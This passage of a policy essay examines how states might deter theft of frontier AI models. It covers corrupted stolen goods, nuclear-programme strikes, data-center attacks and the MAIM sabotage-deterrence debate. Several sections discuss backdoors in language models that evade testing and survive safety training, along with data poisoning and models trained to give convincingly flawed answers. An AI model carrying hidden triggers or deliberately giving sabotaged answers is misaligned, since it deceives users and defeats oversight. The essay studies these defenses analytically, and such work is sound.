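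There is no good evidence that suspicion reduced Soviet theft. The number of requests was growing by about 15% a year, according to the 1985 white paper, but much of its data came from before Weiss's program could have had much effect.

### How corrupted goods could deter theft

To illustrate how the method could work, suppose a sound stolen design saves a state $50 million, while a corrupted one costs it $200 million in wrecked equipment and lost time. The state can use each design unchecked or pay $10 million for a test that always finds the flaw.

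| Share of designs corrupted | Average value if used unchecked | Average value if tested first |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $40 million |
| 5% | $37.5 million | $37.5 million |
| 20% | $0 | $30 million |
| 40% | −$50 million | $20 million |

Corrupting designs lowers V, the value of the prize in the thief's condition. Without a test, corrupting one design in five would make the average theft worthless, but with the test, theft would still be worth something until 80% of the designs were corrupt. The method therefore depends heavily on how hard the flaws are to find. Weiss's goods were supposed to pass inspection and fail later, so a short test might have missed the flaw.

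Deterrence depends on how much of the stolen material the thief believes to be corrupt. A thief who suspects nothing keeps stealing and suffers the losses, but one who becomes very suspicious may reject good designs too, even after the victim has stopped altering them. This is why Weiss thought his plan would "succeed even if compromised". Suspicion had already hindered the Soviets in the 1940s, when Beria distrusted the first atomic reports and Kurchatov's scientists had to check the stolen bomb design.

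By corrupting the goods a thief will steal, the victim avoids several problems with punishment. The victim does not need to identify the thief, since the damage falls on whoever uses the goods. It also does not need to make a public threat or strike anyone, and the government that stole the goods cannot complain without admitting to the theft. The victim can also act on secret evidence. The CIA could use Vetrov's list without telling anyone about Vetrov, whereas the Venona decrypts had been too secret to use in court.

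The method might also remain a better deterrent than a fixed penalty as the stakes rise. Suppose a sound design is worth $5 billion to the thief instead of $50 million. If a corrupted one still costs the thief only $200 million, the victim would have to corrupt about 96% of the designs to make it worthless to steal them and use them untested. But a state that relies on stolen technology for its security may lose far more when that technology fails. If that loss also grows a hundredfold, corrupting 20% is still enough.

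### Testing a stolen AI model

A thief can test a stolen frontier model before relying on it. Standard benchmarks would probably show whether the owner had made the model generally worse. If the model is already on sale, the thief could also buy access and compare its answers with the stolen copy's. This comparison would be harder for an unreleased model.

A flaw that appears only under certain conditions is much harder to find. Dave Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), worries about China planting backdoors in American models. These are hidden behaviors that a particular phrase or situation triggers, and they would also be hard to find if an American company put them in its own models. A backdoor can stay inactive during tests, and some have survived further safety training. Running all the training data through the model might expose one, but someone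 who stole only the weights would not have the data. IAPS's *AI Integrity* calls the available methods of preventing and detecting such tampering "significantly underdeveloped".

A narrow trigger is less likely than a broad one to show up in testing, but it also does less harm because the thief may never encounter it. The thief can also keep to work that is easy to check, such as mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. A hidden flaw would do the most damage where mistakes take a lot of time or effort to discover, such as in a long experiment or in software with a subtle security hole.

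The CIA could give the KGB altered chips and keep the good ones, but an AI company would need a flaw that harmed the thief without harming its own customers. The company could leave a corrupted decoy where a spy would find it, or make the model work properly only with a secret key.

Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested the second idea in *Making Theft Useless* on a simpler target, a company's database of linked facts that a language model consults when answering questions. They added plausible false entries and gave the owner a key to filter them out. A thief's system without the key answered only about 5% of questions correctly, while the owner's answers were unaffected. Advanced methods for cleaning the data raised the thief's accuracy to only 17.7%.

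Wang and colleagues argue that a thief with enough experts to check everything could have built the database himself. That argument is weaker for AI models, because China can already build good models and would steal a better one to save time. China could also assign many experts to test the stolen model. A spy who could reach the weights might also be able to steal the key, which Wang and colleagues assume is safe.

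The closest work on model weights is *Fool's Gold* (2026), by Mark Russinovich of Microsoft. Attackers can alter an open-weight model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Russinovich trained models to respond to this tampering with convincing but wrong instructions. In seven of the eight models he tested, the defense met his criteria, and 51% to 90% of the answers to hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw.

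Repeated questioning weakened the defense. An attacker who compared 64 answers to the same question could assemble a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests to one model, and for considerably more with some others. An attacker who could check every critical detail could do so for about 42% of the requests to the first model. Russinovich did not claim to stop attackers who had another source of correct information, as a government with its own weapons scientists would. His defense also does not affect normal use, so it would do little against a thief who wanted the model for ordinary research.

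No researcher or official appears to have publicly proposed planting flaws in a frontier model's weights to deter a state from stealing them. The closest official proposal came in September 2026, when American security agencies advised altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. Earlier that year, *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) listed data poisoning among the companies' existing defenses and urged the government to help them develop best practices. It also mentioned speculation that Anthropic's coding tool was feeding false training data to copiers.

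Sabotage is better suited to countering distillation than the theft of weights. The company can send altered answers to suspicious accounts and correct ones to everyone else, though it will harm honest customers if it suspects the wrong accounts. A lab that collects millions of answers cannot check them all by hand. Software can test code and mathematics, but many other answers are harder to verify. Because the agencies published their advice, Chinese labs have reason to distrust the answers they collect, even from companies that have altered nothing.

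## Attacks on nuclear programmes

Weiss wanted his altered chips to ruin Soviet projects from within, but a government willing to use force can try to destroy a rival's project outright. Legal penalties punish a thief without taking the stolen technology back, while a successful preventive attack deprives the rival of it, at least for a time. So the more a state fears the technology, the more reason it has to carry out a threat to attack.

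The best evidence on whether attacking a rival's programme works comes from nuclear programmes, which several governments have bombed or sabotaged. Iran's programme began with centrifuges based on designs that Khan stole in the Netherlands.

### Osirak

In 1976 Iraq bought a reactor called Osirak from France. Iraq described it as a scientific project, but Israel was convinced that it served a secret weapons program. Israeli F-16s destroyed it on June 7, 1981. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Israel wanted to strike before the reactor started running, because bombing it later could have caused a meltdown. The UN Security Council condemned the attack, but Israel suffered no lasting penalty.

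The raid destroyed the reactor, which was Israel's stated aim, but it is much less clear that it delayed an Iraqi bomb. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, the political scientist Dan Reiter drew on evidence from Iraqi scientists to argue that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons. He also thought that inspectors would probably have caught Iraq if it had tried to do so.

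Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses new Iraqi sources and finds that the attack on the reactor had mixed effects. Iraq had no covert weapons program before the attack and started one because of it. But without the reactor, it had to enrich uranium, which was harder and slower. Its engineers tried an electromagnetic method that the Manhattan Project had used and the United States had since declassified, and they bought secret centrifuge drawings from German engineers. Bombing a reactor that Iraq had bought openly therefore helped push the country towards stolen designs. The program was very inefficient, but a decade after the attack Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

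Defenders of the raid can reply that Saddam Hussein would have wanted a bomb anyway and that Israel took away his easier route. But Iraq lost its programme because it lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to let UN inspectors dismantle what the bombing had missed. American planners had begun that war with only two nuclear sites on their target list, and the inspectors found more than twenty.

### The Syrian reactor

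On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. American officials later said it was a nearly finished reactor that North Korea had helped to build. Syria denied this and cleared away the ruins, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor.

Syria did not retaliate. Israel said nothing publicly about the attack for more than ten years, partly so that President Bashar al-Assad would not feel forced to respond. There is no sign that Syria built another reactor, which makes this the clearest success among the attacks. It was also unusually easy, because the programme apparently depended on one building and one foreign supplier. A civil war broke out less than four years later, so nobody can tell whether Assad would have tried again.

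### Stuxnet

American officials have told reporters that the United States and Israel made the Stuxnet worm together, though neither country has ever formally admitted it. The worm reached the computers that controlled the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. It changed the speed of the motors until machines broke, while the operators saw normal readings. It probably wrecked about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010.

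Obama administration officials privately estimated that Stuxnet had set Iran back 18 months to two years. That seems high, because Iran soon replaced the centrifuges and produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009. Stuxnet did avoid the war that bombing might have started. But like Weiss's altered goods, it could not deter anyone while it was secret, and Iran kept adding centrifuges after researchers exposed it.

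A 2015 agreement shrank Iran's nuclear program more than attacks had. Iran gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium and put about two thirds of its centrifuges into storage in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel, and two days after the explosion it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60% for the first time. Iran may have wanted more leverage in negotiations anyway, but the sabotage did not make it more cautious.

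### The attacks on Iran since June 2025

According to the Arms Control Association, by June 2025 Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for several bombs within a week and probably built warheads within six months. American intelligence agencies did not think Iran had decided to do so, and it was in talks with Washington. Israel attacked on June 13, and the United States joined on June 22 with bombs designed to reach underground sites. The 12-day campaign hit the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan, and Israel also killed leading nuclear scientists.

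President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the program. Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, reported that early intelligence assessments and the head of the IAEA suggested a delay of only months. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, however, judged in its *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* that the attacks had "effectively destroyed" Iran's centrifuge enrichment program. It later estimated that they had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

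These judgments conflict less than they seem to, because they partly measure different things. Iran may need years to rebuild an industry on that scale, but it already had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and reaching that level takes most of the work needed to reach 90%. By the IAEA's measure, about 42 kg of this material is enough for one bomb after further enrichment, so the stockpile could supply about ten, and a small hidden plant could do the remaining enrichment.

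On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, starting a much larger war in which they killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. As in June 2025, their targets included sites connected with designing and building the weapon itself. According to Vilches Arguello's *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*, the Institute for Science and International Security concluded in May that the strikes had crippled this work and killed people central to it. The institute's founder, David Albright, rejected the idea that Iran had come out of the war stronger.

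Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites officials and experts who thought in August that the attacks had slowed the program without ending it. More than half of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% may be buried at Isfahan, in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iranians can still reach it through a narrow opening.

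Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites, and the IAEA stopped all its verification work in the country after the attack of February 2026, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026). Iran had declared an enrichment plant on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

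The attacks did not make Iran give up the stockpile either. A preliminary deal in June 2026 called on Iran to at least dilute the uranium in return for a sanctions waiver, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Fighting resumed on July 8. International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026) reported that in November, with the two sides talking again, Iran ruled out sending the material abroad.

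The threat of force may have worked better than the attacks. Iran stopped its organized weapons work in 2003, months after the United States invaded Iraq, and for more than twenty years it did not build a bomb. Sanctions and Iran's own doubts about the bomb may also explain this. But if fear of attack was part of the reason, it is now a weaker reason to hold back, because Iran's enemies attacked even though it had not built a bomb.

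### The attack on China that Washington never made

In the early 1960s the United States faced China, a much more powerful rival than Iraq or Syria. President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing China's nuclear sites or sending covert paramilitary teams against them, and they discussed preventive action with senior Taiwanese officials, according to the National Security Archive (2001).

In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, who was negotiating a nuclear test ban in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) think Kennedy was considering military action. The historian Lawrence Freedman doubts that he had any specific plan.

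A State Department study helped end discussion of attacking China's nuclear programme in 1964. It found that a Chinese bomb would change little, according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). The United States could still devastate China, and even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry." Washington would still face border wars and Chinese support for revolutionaries. The department's planners also thought an attack would delay the programme by four or five years at best, and they could not be sure of finding every site.

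That September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb on October 16. The planners had been right to distrust their intelligence. American analysts expected a plutonium bomb, but China used uranium-235, so an attack on the suspected plutonium plant alone would have missed the source of the fuel.

The United States therefore held back partly because it did not see the stakes as decisive. A government that believed a rival was about to gain lasting dominance would not have that reason to hold back, and might think a delay of four or five years well worth a war.

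### When states attack, and how much time they gain

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) tested this idea on a larger sample. They collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and used statistics to see what set these cases apart. States were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, when they felt especially threatened by the other country's programme. The signs of such a threat were a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the target, and very different foreign policy interests.

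Fuhrmann and Kreps found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not hold attackers back, contrary to what many scholars had assumed, and that states would accept substantial costs if they felt threatened enough. This supports the claim that threats of preventive attack become more credible as the stakes rise.

But their study covers targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons, so the retaliation that failed to deter attackers was not nuclear. It also counts attacks that governments only considered, such as the one on China that the United States decided against, so it is better evidence of what tempts a state to attack than of what stops it.

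In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann studied what these attacks achieved. They counted any use of force by a state, in war or peacetime, against facilities connected with a weapons program if the aim was to delay a bomb. The record suggested that attacks could delay a program but were far from certain to do so. Nobody can observe how quickly the target would have built a bomb if it had not been attacked, and historians have disagreed about this for decades in the case of Osirak.

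Governments with advanced nuclear programmes may respond to an attack by speeding them up. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that an attack can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

### When the threat alone is enough

As with Miller's sanctions, the threat of attack may achieve more than the record of actual attacks shows. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) studies this problem with a formal model in which one state decides whether to invest in weapons that would quickly shift the balance of power, and its rival decides whether to start a preventive war.

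If the rival can see the investment, the first state knows that building the weapons would bring an attack, so it does not build them and there is no war. If the rival cannot see the investment, the first state may be tempted to build the weapons in secret and reveal them only once they are finished. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence of a weapons program.

A simplified calculation shows why. Let p be the rival's estimate of the chance that the other side is building the weapons, L the loss that an attack would prevent, and W the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Attacking pays if

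**p·L > W**

If L is $500 billion and W is $100 billion, the rival should attack whenever it thinks the chance is above 20%. If better bombs cut W to $25 billion, the threshold falls to 5%. Debs and Monteiro likewise found that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming. They pointed to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when Iraq no longer had the weapons programmes that Washington feared.

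Higher stakes (a larger L) lower the level of suspicion needed to justify an attack, as cheaper attacks do. This makes the threat more credible but also makes mistakes more likely. If retaliation would cost the rival more than $500 billion, it should not attack even if it is certain its suspicion is correct.

The model helps explain why bombing Iran may have made the problem harder. Before June 2025 inspectors could report on much of Iran's program, and its rivals could have noticed an attempt to build a bomb. Since then its rivals have had to rely on spies and satellites, so Iran has a better chance of building a bomb in secret and they have more reason to attack on suspicion.

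A stolen AI model would be even harder to detect. A thief can copy the weights without leaving a visible trace and run the model in an existing data center. The victim may therefore discover the shift in power only after it has happened, and a threat to attack cannot deter a thief who expects to finish undetected.

### Attacks on data centers

Nobody is known to have bombed a data center to stop a rival's AI project, but Iran has attacked American data centers in the Persian Gulf as part of the 2026 war. According to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), Iran sent drones the day after the United States and Israel started the war, damaging two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain.

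In September, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that Amazon could not restore the Bahrain facility or one of its data zones in the Emirates. The company had told customers to move their work to other regions, and some lost data permanently, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). So a much weaker military power used drones to disable parts of one of the world's largest cloud services for more than six months.

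These were commercial cloud centers, and customers could move to Amazon's other ones. A company that kept copies of its model's weights elsewhere would lose chips and time in such an attack, but would still have the model.

The attacks may also discourage construction. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a vast data center complex in Abu Dhabi but had not signed a lease by September, though there could be other reasons for that. *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reported that the Emirates was considering putting data centers underground, much as Iran had put its centrifuges inside a mountain at Fordow.

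In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*). Iran said it was retaliating for American attacks at Darkhovin, the site of a planned nuclear power station (Williams 2026, *An Amazon data center in Bahrain destroyed*). Data centers had thus become targets for retaliation, even in a third country. But Iran and the United States were already at war, so these strikes are weak evidence of how a government would react if a rival bombed its data centers in peacetime.

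### Whether an attack could stop China

Force works best against a fixed target that the attacker can find. It also helps if the defender is too weak to retaliate and cannot quickly repair the damage.

| Attack | Could the attacker find what mattered? | Could the defender hit back? | Did the damage last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | The reactor, but not the later secret program | Only weakly | Iraq lost the reactor but expanded its program |
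| Syria, 2007 | Yes, apparently a single building | Only weakly | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Stuxnet | Yes, the centrifuges at Natanz | By cyberattack | Only briefly |
| Iran, 2025–2026 | The main plants, but not all the uranium | Yes, across the Gulf | For the plants, but the stockpile probably survived |

A Chinese AI project would meet the first condition only in part. An attacker could find a large data center from satellite images of its buildings and power supply, but could not tell from them whether it was training a frontier model or running a shopping site. Some Chinese labs also rent chips in other countries, so an attacker might have to bomb a data center in a neutral state, possibly one owned by an American company. The model's weights fit on a few drives, which China could keep anywhere.

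China is a strong defender with hundreds of nuclear warheads, and in the calculation above, the risk of nuclear war could raise W beyond almost any L. It could also answer a limited attack in kind, because American companies own far more AI computing power than Chinese ones, and much of it sits in large, unprotected buildings. The United States chose not to attack China in 1964, when China had no nuclear weapons. A cyberattack like Stuxnet would carry less risk of war, but Iran recovered from Stuxnet quickly.

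The third condition is more favorable to an attacker. Iran could make its own centrifuges, but China still struggles to make the most advanced AI chips, and American export controls restrict what it can buy. China might therefore need a long time to replace a destroyed cluster, longer than an American company, which could order new chips from Nvidia.

A short delay might also matter more in AI than it did in nuclear weapons. If a lead of a few months could be decisive, as Aschenbrenner believed, an attack that delayed China by half a year might achieve its purpose even if China then repaired everything. But China could make the same calculation about American data centers, and it would have more reason to attack first because it is behind.

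## The proposal to deter by threatening AI projects with sabotage

Bombing a Chinese data center would be dangerous and might achieve little, but if the threat of bombing worked, a government would never have to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a plan for AI on this idea. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They called the plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first.

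MAIM is meant to deter states from building a dominant AI rather than to punish theft. But a state that steals a frontier model needs data centers to run it, and the victim could threaten those data centers. Whether that would deter a thief depends partly on whether MAIM would work for its original purpose.

### Why a state would sabotage its rival

Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that if one country were close to building superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, its rivals would try to disable the project before it succeeded. The rivals would fear for their survival whether or not that country could control the system. If it loses control, everyone may be in danger. If it keeps control, it may develop new weapons faster than anyone can counter them, and perhaps even find a way around nuclear deterrence.

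They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. A country that was a few months ahead when this began might soon be too far ahead to catch. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that promises would not help, since Russia would not trust an American pledge to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

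States already spy on each other's AI projects. They could escalate by secretly degrading a training run, then move to open cyberattacks on data centers, missile strikes, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) explains that escalating gradually gives the other side a chance to back down. It also points out that the last step shifts from deterrence by denial, which targets the AI project itself, to deterrence by punishment, which targets other things the rival values.

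Hendrycks and colleagues expected states to threaten each other's AI projects with sabotage whether or not anyone planned for it, and wanted to make the standoff safer. They proposed that governments tell each other which projects would provoke an attack, and build data centers in remote places where a strike would kill fewer people. Inspections, eventually with AI's help, would let each side check how the other was using its data centers. States would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals could no longer sabotage them, because rivals would fear such projects most.

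*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that stability requires only that each side be able to see what the other is doing and to sabotage it. Governments could work on improving both abilities, but most of MAIM's critics doubt that they could improve them enough.

### When would a state have to act?

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves a little at a time. Wildeford and Delaney ask in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* when China would decide that American progress had gone too far. Abecassis adds that a model better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, even if nobody built it for that. Developers cannot predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and they keep improving it after training. He thinks a line drawn at fully automated research would come too late, because AI might then advance too fast for a rival to respond.

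Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They also deny that a threat needs a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be.

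That comparison only partly answers the objection. A national blackout is a recognizable event, but a lab could go from mostly to fully automated research without anyone outside noticing. In November 2026, Amodei said that AI could not yet build its successors without people, but might soon. He had full access to his own company's work, while a foreign intelligence service would have to make the same judgment from a distance.

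Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies and satellites can follow chips and data centers, but that progress also comes from better algorithms, which leave few visible traces. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly for this reason. Arnold also expects states to spread false information about their progress. A government may overestimate its rival and sabotage a harmless project, such as a new national cloud service, or underestimate it and act too late.

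Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors thought the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to attack a project it cannot see, and it cannot see the project until the rival gives in to the threat. The state could instead threaten something visible, such as ordinary data centers or other industry, but that would be much closer to blackmail.

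Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals at least include ways to improve visibility. This is a fair defense of inspections but a weaker defense of the threats, since a state that has promised to attack certain projects is under more pressure to act on a doubtful report.

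### How much damage would sabotage do?

Developers watch their training runs closely and save copies of the model as they go. If a lab saves a copy every day and takes a week to discover tampering, it can go back to the last sound copy and lose about a week. Attacks that destroy chips would set a lab back further, but Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet probably missed most of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both countries' projects but never stopped them.

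In March 2025, three RAND researchers argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) that a state that halted its project in response to the threat would lose essentially the same thing as a state whose project was sabotaged. So a threatened state might as well carry on and hope that the attack failed or never came.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to continue. That state would have to spend heavily to protect its project, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also think sabotage could do more lasting damage than the critics allow. Frontier models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months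 or years. These are good reasons to expect delay, but a rival that accepts the delay and continues has not been deterred.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the whole scheme would depend on the threat of missiles and become dangerously unstable. Michael Mazarr, one of the three RAND researchers, doubts that missiles would be enough. In a later essay, he writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons (Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*).

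### The temptation to go first

Game theory gives another reason to doubt that threats of sabotage would deter states from building superintelligence. Nuclear deterrence is stable because neither side can gain by attacking first when it would be destroyed in return. But a state that builds superintelligence while its rival holds back might win everything, and if sabotage stops it, it may lose only the project.

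Suppose shared restraint is worth 50 points to each state, winning the race is worth 1,000, and a sabotaged project is worth nothing. Racing is then the better choice unless the rival's sabotage has at least a 95% chance of success. As the prize grows, the chance needed to deter racing approaches 100%, and an infinite prize would justify racing at any odds short of certain failure. But assuming an infinite prize is too strong, because it implies that even the threat of nuclear war would not deter a state. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a state would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences if it expected a determined response.

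Even states that would rather hold back may attack out of fear. If each expects to be attacked once it seems close to superintelligence, each has a reason to attack first. The RAND researchers warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with both sides studying each other's labs almost to the point of paranoia. They also noted that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could probably prevent the attack, which gives each side a reason to hurry.

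Hendrycks and Khoja again blame the race for these dangers, and they think agreed warning steps and constant communication would reduce them. Neither side has much evidence. The attacks on nuclear programs show that states sometimes strike on suspicion, but the targets could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### Would China or the United States carry out the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney think sabotage could itself be deterred. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore decide that attacking American data centers was riskier than accepting the chance of American domination. They might also never be certain enough of that domination to attack. Training an AI model is a normal commercial activity, and firing missiles at a data center to stop it would go far beyond what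 states accept in peacetime.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect those norms to change as governments come to understand superintelligence. They compare this to nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They describe sabotage as self-defense against a state seeking total power.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney later estimated a 70% chance that China would come to expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If it did, he gave a 60% chance that it would use sabotage to delay American AI development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25% for the whole sequence. The numbers are personal judgments, but they show how each step of MAIM can seem plausible while the whole sequence remains unlikely.

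Mazarr would instead have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while watching each other closely and hardening and dispersing their own infrastructure. He expects AI to advance through many small steps, quickly in some fields and slowly in others, so that no single moment would give one country absolute power. RAND's Karl Mueller has also moved toward resilience, with a plan called AGI Rideout to protect AI facilities and the wider AI industry (Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*).

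If Mazarr is right about gradual progress, stealing one model would rarely be decisive, and milder penalties would be more likely to deter it. But he concedes that governments' beliefs will matter as much as the facts.

### Aiming the threat at a thief

A threat against theft avoids one of MAIM's weaknesses because a government could say exactly what it forbids. Copying a company's weights is a distinct act that no state commits by accident. However, the company may never notice that its weights were copied.

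To deter theft, sabotage must also destroy things the thief already had. A thief who loses only the stolen model is no worse off than if it had never stolen it, apart from the cost of the operation. This is the RAND researchers' objection in another form.

The thief's condition can be adapted to show how much. Let q be the chance that, after a successful theft, the victim finds the model, attacks, and destroys its whole value to the thief. Let D be the thief's other losses in the attack. Theft then pays if

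**s(V − q(V + D)) > K**

In the earlier example, the operation's cost, K, was only $50 million against a prize worth $100 billion, so it can be ignored here. Without K, theft is no longer worthwhile once D exceeds V(1 − q)/q.

| Chance that the victim's attack succeeds (q) | Other losses needed to deter theft of a $100 billion prize (D) |
|---|---|
| 20% | $400 billion |
| 50% | $100 billion |
| 80% | $25 billion |

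The thief's chance of stealing the model, s, drops out because the victim attacks only if the theft succeeds.

China could lose a lot in such an attack, because it would probably run a stolen model in the same data centers as its own models and could not easily replace the chips. If AI came to look decisive, China's own projects would also become more valuable to it, so the threat, unlike a fine, would grow with the stakes. The threat would be weakest against the countries that depend most on stealing, such as Russia, which has no major AI project and so would have much less to lose.

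But q may be low. Training a frontier model takes a large number of closely connected chips for months, which gives a saboteur a target, but copies of a finished model can run in many data centers at once. A thief that lost one site could restart the model at another. Building a successor would still take a large cluster for experiments, so sabotage might limit what the thief did with the model even if it could not take the model away.

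### Sabotage compared with sanctions

The penalties the United States has used against AI theft are tiny next to the losses in the table, whereas sabotage could do enough damage to deter a state that believed the stakes were decisive. But Wildeford and Delaney's point about escalation applies here too, because the United States would be attacking a nuclear power over a theft that had killed nobody.

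Recent events do not make such a threat more believable. Washington held back from blacklisting DeepSeek because it feared a quarrel with Beijing, and a missile strike would cause a far worse one. A cyberattack is more plausible because officials could approve it in secret, without upsetting trade talks in public, and deny it afterward. But a secret attack is much less effective as a warning, since the thief may blame a technical fault, as Iran did with Stuxnet. The attacker would have to tell the thief privately what it had done and why.

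Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss objections about attribution and retaliation because MAIM does not rely on either. Under MAIM, a rival attacks a project it fears, regardless of who runs it or what they have done. The objections do apply when the threatened attack is a response to theft, because the victim has to know who stole the model and where it is running.

Sanctions also require the victim to name the culprit, but they require less information about the model itself. The United States sanctioned Ding's company without having to locate a data center. Proving that a model was stolen would be difficult if the thief never offered it to the public. Investigators could look for watermarks or compare its answers with the original's, but they would first need access to it. A defector or an intercepted message might convince a president, but probably not an allied government whose support American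 officials wanted.

Even certainty about the theft would not justify an attack without good evidence of where the model is running. Suppose the United States knows that China has stolen a model but thinks it equally likely to be in any one of ten data centers. In the earlier example, a preventive attack was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 20%. Here, an attack on any one site has a 10% chance of hitting the right one. Attacking all ten would hit the model but would also multiply the damage and the risk of war.

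Mistakes are also much more serious with bombing than with sanctions. A company that the Treasury wrongly sanctions can protest, sue and come off the list, but wrongly bombing a data center may kill people and start a war.

A victim would not need to prove theft if it threatened to sabotage any rival project that passed a certain level of ability, whether or not the project used a stolen model. That would be MAIM in its original form, but it would not deter theft in particular. A state that faced sabotage even for building a powerful model honestly would gain nothing by refusing to steal one, so the threat would fail Schelling's test.

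After the theft, the victim might offer to refrain from sabotage if the thief deleted the weights, but the thief could delete one copy in front of inspectors and keep another. The two sides could more easily agree to limit what large data centers did, because inspectors could check some of that activity.

### Could theft keep the peace?

Under MAIM, rivals attack because they fear falling hopelessly behind. Stealing the leader's model is another way to keep up, and it doesn't have to destroy anything. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that theft could keep China competitive even if its own AI industry could not, which would make American domination less likely. A reader replying to their essay called stealing weights "arguably a type of maiming attack", because it narrows the gap between states.

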